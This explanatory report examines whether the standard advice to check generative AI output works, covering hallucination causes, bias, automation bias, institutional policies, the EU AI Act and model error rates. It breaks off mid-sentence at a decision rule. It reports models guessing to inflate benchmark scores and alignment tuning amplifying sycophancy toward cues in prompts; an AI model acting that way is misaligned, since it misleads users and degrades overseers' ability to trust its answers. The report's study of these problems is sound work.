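# Human Checking of Generative AI Output: The Standard Advice and Whether It Works

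## What the advice says and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. Most people use it through a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. Governments, universities, courts and employers that allow these tools tend to give users the same advice, which is to check the output before using it because they remain responsible for it.

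*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the UK's Government Communications, describes a hypothetical analyst, Nithya, who has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she knows little about. She asks a chatbot for the research, finds the answer convincing, looks it over quickly for obvious errors and pastes it into her document. She has no time to compare it with official sources. Colleagues begin to cite the briefing before anyone discovers that the information was wrong. Many offices have a rule for this situation, and the guide gives a sample of the usual wording: "I will check my outputs before using them". Nithya could have signed that in good faith, because her quick look for obvious errors was a check of sorts.

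The advice makes three claims:

1. The output can be false.
2. The output can be biased.
3. The user must therefore check it, and answers for it if it is wrong.

The University of Edinburgh's March 2026 guidance is a typical version of the standard advice. It warns of plausible but inaccurate output, calls human oversight the core ingredient of accuracy, and tells readers that they are responsible for due diligence on whatever they share. Researchers can explain fairly well why the software produces falsehoods and bias. The instruction to check assumes that people will do it and that they will find the errors when they do.

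### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. The term is standard but contentious. The University of Edinburgh objects that it suggests a human experience and shifts responsibility away from developers.

The first cause is how developers train the models. They adjust a model until it predicts each next word well across a very large body of text. That text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns only what fluent statements look like. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) concludes that when the model has no answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking.

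Some things, such as spelling, follow patterns that a model can learn, and large models rarely misspell. Other facts are arbitrary, and OpenAI compares these to pets' birthdays. Software can learn to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photo.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, made the argument precise. They compared producing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, and proved that

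err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of statements the model would misjudge when sorting an even mix of valid and invalid ones. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements the model could produce, and δ measures miscalibration, which the authors argue is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a date never appeared in the training text, the model can judge it little better than chance, so the bound on err is high. A related result covers facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there do, we should expect a model that has finished only this first stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text was true.

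Later training removes some of these errors. But most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing, as a student can on a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model ranks higher if only right answers count. OpenAI concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

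Missing knowledge explains only some errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that many errors persist even when the model correctly answers separate questions about the relevant facts. Because the model can combine correct facts wrongly, a user who asks the chatbot to confirm each fact separately may get only correct answers and still keep a wrong conclusion.

A model is also more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer that concept is in its training text, according to research that *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and people consult chatbots about these fields because they lack the expertise themselves. Nithya was in the same position with her unfamiliar policy, so looking for obvious errors was the check least likely to help her.

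### Why they reproduce slants

Bias here means a systematic tilt for or against a group or a view. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to training data that represent groups unevenly or contain stereotypes and inaccuracies.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved versions of small open models from different points in training to see how stereotypes develop. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so, such as "Italy is full of lazy people" and "Italy is full of diligent people". A model without the stereotype would favour each version about half the time. In one model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% or so of the initial training, while the model was also acquiring basic fluency, and most of it remained after later stages. The preference was stronger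 where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. The researchers conjecture that models pick up stereotypes in the same way as they pick up language, which is consistent with this correlation but not proved by it. Leaving out text from Reddit, a suspected source of bias, brought gender scores closer to even but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial chatbots.

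When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of two text collections, the models favoured the stereotype in about 61% to 63% of cases on one test. Nobody checking the output could detect a bias of that size from a single answer.

The wording of a question can also slant the answer. After initial training, developers use alignment tuning to adapt a model to instructions and human preferences. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that models before this tuning almost never follow cues such as a suggested answer, and that tuning amplifies the internal pattern behind such behaviour three- to fivefold. Government Communications gives the example of an imagined researcher, Jordan, who asks a chatbot to summarise findings that demonstrate a positive effect and receives a summary that plays down everything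 else. Every sentence in that summary could be true, in which case a fact-check would pass it.

### The person in the loop

Policy documents use the term "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which a person must review or approve output before it takes effect. Government Communications doubts that this works unless the reviewer has enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the tool. Its example is Sarah, a hiring manager who must check an AI tool's scores for job applications. Her employer therefore has a human in the loop, but each score comes with a short, plausible-sounding rationale and she changes none of the scores.

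Research on this problem is much older than chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators in industrial control rooms and pilots on flight decks. Engineers had automated the work because machines did it better, then left a person to watch for failures. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. The paper also argues that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, since the person has no sound basis for overruling it.

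*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments to date and separated two problems. Complacency is poor monitoring, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation while discounting contrary evidence or not looking for it. It leads people to miss problems that the machine did not flag and to act on wrong recommendations. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. It concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which raises doubts about a policy that consists largely of instructions.

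After ChatGPT brought chatbots to a mass public in late 2022, institutions applied an old safeguard to the new tools, which was to have a person check the output. The older findings on human checking may not fully apply, because a control-room operator watches a display that barely changes, whereas a chatbot user reads new text she asked for. There is some evidence of a similar pattern, though. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks and found that greater confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, while greater confidence in one's own skill was associated with more. These results are self-reported, and the survey cannot show whether the confidence or the level of critical thinking came first.

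### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress the difference because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting right output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output, which requires the user to tell them apart.

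An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score can hide that requirement. Participants received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials, through interfaces that presented it differently. The table compares two of these conditions with a person who accepts all the advice. The last column combines the other two, weighted by how often the advice was right.

| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Appropriate response overall |
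|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 67.8% | 43.8% | about 62% |
| Condition 4 | 77.4% | 35.4% | about 67% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 75% |

People in condition 4 scored better overall but caught fewer errors, simply because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right. Someone who followed all of it without checking would have scored higher than either group. Both groups followed correct advice only 12 or 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so neither was very good at telling the two apart. A measure that changes how often people accept advice therefore doesn't necessarily make them better at checking it. Whether a 75% score is tolerable depends on the consequences of the missed errors, which the score doesn't include.

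These definitions fit chatbots imperfectly. Earlier experiments typically used systems that predict a single label, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, and a person could accept or reject it. A chatbot's briefing contains dozens of statements, so Nithya could rely appropriately on most of them and still pass on a harmful error.

### What critical thinking asks of a user

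Policies often tell users to think critically without saying what that involves. The workers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed described fairly concrete habits: setting a clear goal before asking, refining the prompt, judging the answer by the standards of the task, and checking it against outside sources and their own expertise. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) adds a willingness to learn how the models work and where they fail, and reflection on the consequences of relying on the answer.

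For Nithya, this would have meant deciding what the briefing had to establish, opening an official source for each statement that a decision might depend on, and asking who would act on the document if it were wrong. She would also have needed to know that a model may well get the details of an obscure policy wrong. In six studies with a total of 1,341 people, Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire about these habits. People who scored higher were also more accurate at judging a chatbot's claims in a fact-checking task, but this correlation doesn't show whether teaching the habits would raise accuracy.

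Critical thinking covers more than avoiding overreliance. Lee and colleagues observe that a user who accepts a correct but mediocre answer has not over-relied, but may not have thought much either. The same workers named time pressure and unfamiliar subjects among the things that stopped them thinking critically, and Nithya faced both.

### From skepticism to verification to reliance

The advice to "check the output" covers several steps, which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Any one of these steps can fail while the others look sound. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against something else, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect what one decides or publishes.

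A user may never become skeptical of an answer. Sarah saw plausible scores and had no reason to stop. People busy with a task seldom ask whether what they are reading is true unless something makes them wonder. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people can start to doubt an answer because something in it looks odd, or because they know that a kind of content, such as citations or figures, is often wrong. Fluent text is much less likely to look odd, so users have to rely on knowing which kinds of content are often wrong.

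Skeptical users may also leave an answer unchecked or accept it despite their doubts. One obstacle that Government Communications lists is that users who took up the tool to save time do not want to spend that time checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Among those who over-relied on it most, a typical pattern was to hesitate over a false statement and then accept it.

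Nithya's quick read was not verification by this definition, because she didn't compare the text with anything outside it. Even an attempt at verification can miss errors. If she had looked up a report that the chatbot cited and checked only that it existed, she would have missed a wrong figure attributed to that report.

A person can find an error in an answer and still rely on the answer. Nithya might correct the wrong figure but keep the recommendation that was based on it. Someone who rejects an answer on a general suspicion avoids relying on it without verifying anything, and may be rejecting a correct answer.

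Measures meant to improve checking act on different links in this chain. A notice that the AI can make mistakes is intended to make people more skeptical. A link to the source makes verification easier. A rule that a second person must sign off on the document delays reliance. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured skepticism directly. When reliance on wrong answers falls, people may have caught the errors, or they may only have accepted fewer answers overall, right or wrong.

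## What institutions require of people who use AI output

An office that wants a better rule than "I will check my outputs before using them" can borrow from many published texts. Governments and universities have written guidance for their staff, and AI companies include a duty to check in the terms that users accept. All of these texts are based on the concern that output may be false, but they differ on which outputs need a check, who does it, what it involves, what to record and who is responsible for a mistake.

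The guides differ partly because they are written for different readers. The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025), which succeeded a 2024 framework for generative AI, is for departments that build and buy AI systems as well as civil servants who use them, so much of it covers testing and procurement. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* is a short page for employees checking a chatbot's answer.

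### Every output or only the risky ones

The University of Leeds' *Using AI outputs* sets the strictest rule, requiring independent verification of all outputs from all generative AI tools. The university reasons that these tools produce convincing text whether or not it has a factual basis, so users cannot safely exempt an output because it looks trustworthy. A universal rule also spares users from judging the risk themselves. Nithya was badly placed to do that because she knew little about the policy in her briefing.

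Taken literally, though, the rule covers a list of suggested headings, which contains nothing to verify. Staff who cannot follow a rule exactly are likely to decide privately which parts to ignore, and their employer will not know which parts they chose.

Other institutions reserve their strongest controls for high-risk uses. The UK Government wants people to validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. The New Zealand Government's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* tells staff to apply every control in their agency's risk framework when a use is high-risk or high-impact, and recommends a formal impact assessment for significant work. Both governments also tell staff to check generated information in general, even when the risk is low.

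Concentrating checks on high-risk uses puts the effort where mistakes do most harm, but someone has to decide in advance which uses are high-risk. Desk research for an internal briefing doesn't sound risky, and it becomes risky only when someone bases a decision on it.

The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* requires staff to review all output before using it, but the output need only be "accurate enough for your purpose". Meaningful human review is also required where AI could affect individuals or public services. This is probably the easiest of these rules to follow, because it allows a lighter check for minor tasks, but it relies on users to judge how accurate is accurate enough, even when they are in a hurry.

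The UK Government accepts that human review in real time is impossible for chatbots that answer the public directly. Departments must instead test the product fully before launch, check the live tool regularly, and give users a way to report problems and trigger a human review.

The AI companies' terms are broad but loosely worded. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy and appropriateness before "using or sharing" it, with human review "as appropriate", which leaves the user to decide when review is needed. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any output without independently confirming that it is accurate. This duty covers only output the user relies on, so someone who reads an answer for ideas and then discards it has nothing to confirm. The same clause covers actions the software takes for the user, such as operating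 other programs. These actions are harder to confirm in time because they may take effect before the user looks at them.

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid some uses of output even when a person has checked it. Users may not use output about someone in ways that could affect that person legally or materially, for example in decisions on employment, credit or housing. Sarah, the hiring manager with the AI scores, would break these terms if she used a personal account for that work, however carefully she checked the scores. OpenAI has separate terms for businesses, and for residents of the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

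### The user or a second person

The University of Leeds requires the person who used the tool to check the output. Anyone who later wants to reuse that output takes over this duty and must also cite the output's origin. Under such a rule, each colleague who quoted Nithya's briefing would have had to check the part they quoted, if they knew a chatbot had written it.

The user is the obvious person to check AI output because she knows what she asked for and what the text is for, and she already has it in front of her. But she also has a deadline, and she may have used the tool because she didn't know enough to write the text herself.

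The New Zealand Government also involves people other than the user. In its example, an employee who uses AI to summarise a long public document for a website tells a manager about the tool and asks a colleague to review the summary. Before the summary is published, someone should double-check that it is accurate, culturally appropriate and not missing key context.

The New Zealand Government's *Misinformation, hallucinations and GenAI* gives a second example, close to Nithya's situation, in which an employee uses AI to learn about an unfamiliar topic for policy work. The employee should examine the citations, compare the information with credible sources and with experts or relevant communities, and tell a manager about the tool. Information must be "absolutely verified and approved" before it goes to the public. That last requirement would not have covered Nithya's briefing, which was internal,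 but the advice to consult sources and experts would have.

A colleague reads the text fresh and has no stake in calling it finished. But a colleague who sees only the finished text can miss how the prompt shaped it. Even a careful reader of researcher Jordan's summary might not have known that he had asked only for findings that demonstrated a positive effect. The University of Leeds requires checks on prompts and input data as well as outputs, and a second reviewer would need to see the prompt too. The user and the reviewer may also each assume that the other has done the checking.

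People may skip an optional second review when they trust the tool most. Government Communications describes how Sarah trusted the scores, partly because her employer had provided the tool, and so decided against a second assessor.

Rules also change when organisations shorten them. The poster on human control in the UK Government's *AI Playbook principles* tells teams to "make sure a trained and qualified person reviews outputs". This wording adds a qualification for the reviewer but omits the high-risk threshold. An employee who has seen only the poster could reasonably conclude that every output needs a trained reviewer, or that she already counts as a trained reviewer herself.

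### What counts as a check

British Columbia's page comes closest to a procedure. The first step is to ask whether the response makes sense: whether it stays on topic, answers the whole question, has the right level of detail and tone, and is consistent. The Government of British Columbia then lists what to verify:

- names of people, places and organisations
- dates, numbers and statistics
- references to laws, policies and procedures
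- quotes and citations

The page says employees should compare AI output with primary and authoritative sources, such as official websites, original documents or data, and peer-reviewed publications. It also warns that links in an answer may be outdated, broken or unrelated, so users have to confirm that each source is real, relevant and reliable.

Only the second step is verification as Blanchard and colleagues use the word. The first step checks whether the answer fits the question and is consistent with itself. This can expose a contradiction, but a false briefing can be consistent, complete and in the right tone. Nithya did a version of the first step when she looked quickly for obvious errors, and her document would have passed under a rule that required only that step.

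The other texts mostly set a standard without saying how to meet it. The University of Leeds wants "independent" verification but doesn't define it on its page about outputs. It does require authors who publicise output to describe how they validated it, which is hard to do without a method. The Scottish Government asks whether output is accurate enough, reliable and appropriate for the people affected. The UK Government tells teams to be clear about the objective measures they use to assess output, which suits a team testing a tool on a thousand cases better than an analyst checking one briefing.

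Anthropic's terms warn that output may look accurate because of its "level of detail or specificity" and still contain material errors. A precise figure should therefore be checked against its source, even though its precision can make it seem reliable.

Some advice is about how to write prompts. The New Zealand Government suggests making them specific and prescriptive, and telling the model to return "I do not know" when it is unsure. This may reduce guessing, but it isn't a check, because the user hasn't compared the output with an outside source.

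### Accuracy and bias in the same sentence

Institutions routinely warn that AI output may be false or biased, and some tell users to check for both problems as if one reading could catch them. They rarely offer equally good methods for the two checks.

| Text | For accuracy | For bias |
|---|---|---|
| Government of British Columbia | Compare listed kinds of fact with authoritative sources | Ask five questions about the text; do not use it if it feels biased |
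| New Zealand Government | Check that output is truthful and factual | Check that output is non-discriminatory; seek people with other viewpoints |
| University of Leeds | Verify every output independently | Check data, prompts and outputs; discuss the effects of bias |
| Scottish Government | Check that output is accurate enough for its purpose | Consider whether the system could introduce bias |
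| UK Government | Verify generated information | Consider sources of bias throughout development; monitor the tool |
| OpenAI | Evaluate accuracy for the intended use | No mention in the accuracy clause |
| Anthropic | Confirm accuracy independently | No mention in the reliance clause |

The Government of British Columbia gives users the most guidance. Its five questions are whether some identities come across more positively than others, whether important perspectives or groups are missing, whether the text subtly favours one viewpoint, whether it treats certain perspectives as the default, and whether it relies on clichés or generalisations about a group. If Jordan had been willing to answer the question about missing perspectives honestly, he could have noticed that his summary was one-sided.

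These questions suit prose, but they would not have helped Sarah much. A slightly low score for one applicant shows no stereotype or missing viewpoint, and each rationale she read was plausible. Someone would have to compare many applicants to see a bias in the scores. The instruction to discard whatever "feels biased" is also weak, because a reader who shares a text's slant may not notice it.

The UK Government and the Scottish Government focus more on the system. Under the UK principles, teams should look for unrepresentative data and deployments with unfair effects, and monitor tools for bias once they are in use. This approach suits a problem like Sarah's. A rule for individual users can cover slanted wording, but the organisation has to test the tool for bias that appears only across many outputs.

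The University of Leeds acknowledges that nobody can always remove every trace of bias. It expects users to consider at reasonable length what effects error and bias might have and how to minimise them, and to include that discussion in any document that reports the use of AI. The New Zealand Government suggests asking the AI system for other perspectives and then checking them with people who know each viewpoint. That check matters because a chatbot's account of what a community thinks is also AI output that needs checking.

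### Recording the check and disclosing the AI

Many rules require people to disclose that AI helped produce a text but not to record how they checked it. A reviewer who sees only the disclosure can't tell what checks were done.

The University of Leeds asks people not to publicise AI output without describing its AI origin and the methods used to manage data, deal with bias and validate the result. The New Zealand Government wants agencies to be clear that AI produced the information and that people can challenge it. The Scottish Government expects services to be able to explain why they use AI, how its output contributes to decisions and what safeguards exist.

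UK central government departments must document the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making under the public Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government also wants automated replies to the public to be labelled as automated. The public can then find out that a department uses a tool, but the department's entry under the standard would not show whether an official checked a particular answer.

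OpenAI has a narrower rule that users may not represent output as human-generated. Someone who pastes a chatbot's text into a briefing without disclosing it has arguably not claimed that a human wrote it, although putting her own name on it comes close.

Disclosing AI use takes little effort and gives the next reader a reason to be skeptical. If Nithya's colleagues had known where her text came from, some might have looked up the facts before citing them. But disclosure alone can also shift the checking to people who have less time and context than the author. Keeping a record of checks takes more effort, and people can fill it in mechanically, as Bainbridge observed of operators' logs. Requiring the page number of the passage that supports a figure makes this harder than a box marked "checked" does, because people usually have to open the source to find it.

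### Who is responsible

These institutions all hold people responsible, but not always the same people. The Government of British Columbia tells employees that they are the decision-makers and should treat the tool as a research assistant. The Scottish Government tells those who run a service that AI does not reduce their responsibility for the service's decisions.

The UK Government assigns responsibility at several levels. End users are responsible for the outputs and decisions of the AI systems they use. Each project also needs a senior responsible owner, a named official who is accountable for its use of AI. Contracts should set out commercial suppliers' liabilities. This makes it harder for an organisation to blame a bad output solely on the last person who handled it.

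The companies' terms put almost all of the risk on the customer. Users of OpenAI's consumer services accept that they use output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI's *Business Terms* make customers solely responsible for evaluating it. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic has a similar cap, but it counts only six months of payments. Both caps apply only as far as the law permits.

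A sensible argument for making users responsible is that they have the most control over whether an answer ends up in a school essay or a legal brief, which a developer cannot know. But employees usually don't choose their deadlines, tools or amount of training, and making them responsible for the result doesn't give them more control over these.

### Where advice becomes law in the European Union

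Government and university guidance binds staff only through their employment, if it binds them at all, and terms of use bind customers by contract. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties for providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and for deployers, the organisations that use them. Two of its articles deal directly with checking.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. The European Commission explained this requirement in a set of questions and answers in 2025. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), even staff who only used generative AI needed training on risks such as hallucination. The Commission also said that asking staff to read a system's instructions might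 be "ineffective and insufficient", as quoted in the law firm Sidley's *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers*.

The EU has since weakened the duty, so the 2025 explanations describe a stronger one than now applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators argued that a stringent obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

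Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit. A tool like Sarah's would probably count as high-risk if her employer used it in the EU, but a general chatbot that helps with a briefing ordinarily would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

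The provision names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on output, especially when a system supplies recommendations for people's decisions. Statutes rarely name a psychological tendency and require someone to guard against it. The safeguard required here is awareness, but if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about the limits of training and instructions, a reviewer could know all about the tendency and still show it.

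*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and contains an awareness requirement that is hard to enforce. Sarah's case suggests why context matters. Her tool's developer could add a warning about overreliance but could not decide how many applications she had to review in an afternoon. The Act does give deployers a separate duty under Article 26, which Data Protection Report describes as ensuring that staff have enough training to handle the system and oversee it.

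The most demanding check applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

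Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

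### How organisations place the person in practice

Most of the guidance imagines one person with one answer in front of her. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations, some in regulated fields and some not, had put a human in the loop for generative AI. They found three recurring arrangements:

1. **AI recommendation.** The AI produces an output and the end user verifies it.
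2. **AI-supported work.** People do the core work, and the AI contributes within structured checkpoints.
3. **AI-led workflows.** The AI carries out a sequence of steps, while people supervise at set gates and handle exceptions.

Nithya used the first arrangement, where "check the output" makes the most sense. If she had researched the policy herself and used the chatbot only to suggest gaps in her draft, she would have been closer to the second arrangement and would have known the subject well enough to judge the chatbot's suggestions. In an AI-led workflow, the advice doesn't specify which step to inspect, and an error at an early step may affect everything that reaches the next gate.

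Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the oversight arrangement that organisations regard as workable, and argue that uniform oversight fails because it ignores those differences. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a few organisations. It shows which arrangements managers found practicable, but not how many errors each one caught. Still, it is a good reason to be wary of a policy that covers every use of AI in an organisation with a single sentence.

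### Why a signed promise is weak

Government Communications groups disclaimers, fair-use policies and clauses such as "I will check my outputs before using them" together as ways of assigning ownership of the risk to users. It calls this a "may contain nuts" approach, after the warnings on food packets. People with allergies miss those warnings, sometimes fatally, and users of AI tools will miss disclaimers too. The obstacles it lists include users who have forgotten terms they read once and users who don't know how to tell whether an output is biased.

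The deeper objection is that a promise does not change working conditions. It would not have given Nithya more time or made the optional training from Sarah's employer compulsory. Government Communications wrote these cases as thought experiments, so they illustrate how a clause can fail but not how often it does.

Its three conditions of time, expertise and authority are a useful test for the other texts. The Scottish Government covers authority by requiring that those responsible for a service be able to challenge and override AI output. The UK Government wants human reviewers who can identify risks effectively and intervene. Article 14's two-person rule requires competence, training and authority but doesn't mention time, which is the condition an employer can most easily remove without changing the policy.

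### Rewriting a vague rule

The sample clause leaves every choice open. For an office that produces policy briefings, a more specific version could read as follows:

1. This rule applies to any briefing that contains text or facts from a chatbot. It does not apply to private notes that nobody else will use.
2. Before circulating the briefing, the author opens an official source or original document for every name, date, figure, quotation and reference to a law or policy. The source must support the sentence. Another chatbot answer does not count.
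3. The author puts the source and page number beside each of these statements, and deletes or labels as "unchecked" anything without support.
4. A colleague who knows the policy reads the briefing together with the prompts. The colleague looks for missing evidence, viewpoints and affected groups, and may stop the briefing from going out.
5. The briefing states that the author used AI and names the colleague who reviewed it.
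6. The manager who sets the deadline allows time for these steps. If there is no time, the manager decides whether to send a briefing with unchecked statements, and answers for that decision.

This rule takes its list of facts largely from British Columbia, the idea of involving a colleague from New Zealand, and the inspection of prompts from Leeds. The last point responds to the criticism from Government Communications. Under this rule, Nithya could not have met her deadline by skimming the text for obvious errors. She would have had to ask her manager for more time or for permission to circulate a document clearly marked "unchecked".

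## Deciding whether a person should check an output and how thoroughly

A rule like the one for briefings takes staff time on every document, so an office has to decide which outputs to check. Checking is worthwhile when errors are common or serious and the checker is likely to find them.

### How often current models are wrong

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the current set is deliberately hard.

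Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know, rather than the share of all answers that are wrong, as the name might suggest.

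The difference is large. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, but the published scores imply that Astra gets between 12% and 21% of all questions wrong. The 59% applies only to a minority of questions, because Astra answers more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

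The table shows the same conversion for four models. Some of the correct answers and hallucination rates come from the current results and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The others were calculated from the firm's net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The last column leaves out refusals and partial answers.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
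|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is rarely wrong, but it leaves about half the questions without a correct answer. The last column is the most useful for deciding whether to check an answer, since a refusal leaves nothing to check. The effort setting also matters. At medium effort, Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% instead of 11%.

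Models also make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. They started from questions that at least one of five models had failed in May or June 2026, and wrote close variants of each to make groups of four. Of the 18 models they then tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

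The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. The top five models would do so for 85.8% of families on average. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in particular kinds of question, and questions that depended on visual perception accounted for 73% of them. An office can use this by finding out which of its own tasks a model tends to get wrong. But one successful trial of a chatbot is weak evidence of how it will handle a slightly different question.

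People took the same test without tools, answering one question from each family, and got 90.8% right. Kelly and colleagues had already dropped every question that more than a quarter of people missed, and they attributed all the remaining misses to human error rather than unclear questions. The comparison with the models is rough because the models also answered the variants. Still, a person checking easy answers can evidently make more mistakes than the model did.

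Longer answers have more places to go wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The press release from the EBU (2025) gives these results:

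- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions
- 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information

A BBC/EBU toolkit describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, so the 45% includes answers with correct facts but wrong sources. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted the study, but all four companies' assistants have changed since the journalists tested them, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of current error rates.

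In medicine, the most common serious errors in AI answers are omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on cases that general physicians had referred to specialists. Depending on the model, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was safer than none. A high error rate is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show that a person would do better without the AI.

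### The decision rule

Suppose an office can either release an output as it is or have someone check it first. Checking is worthwhile on average when

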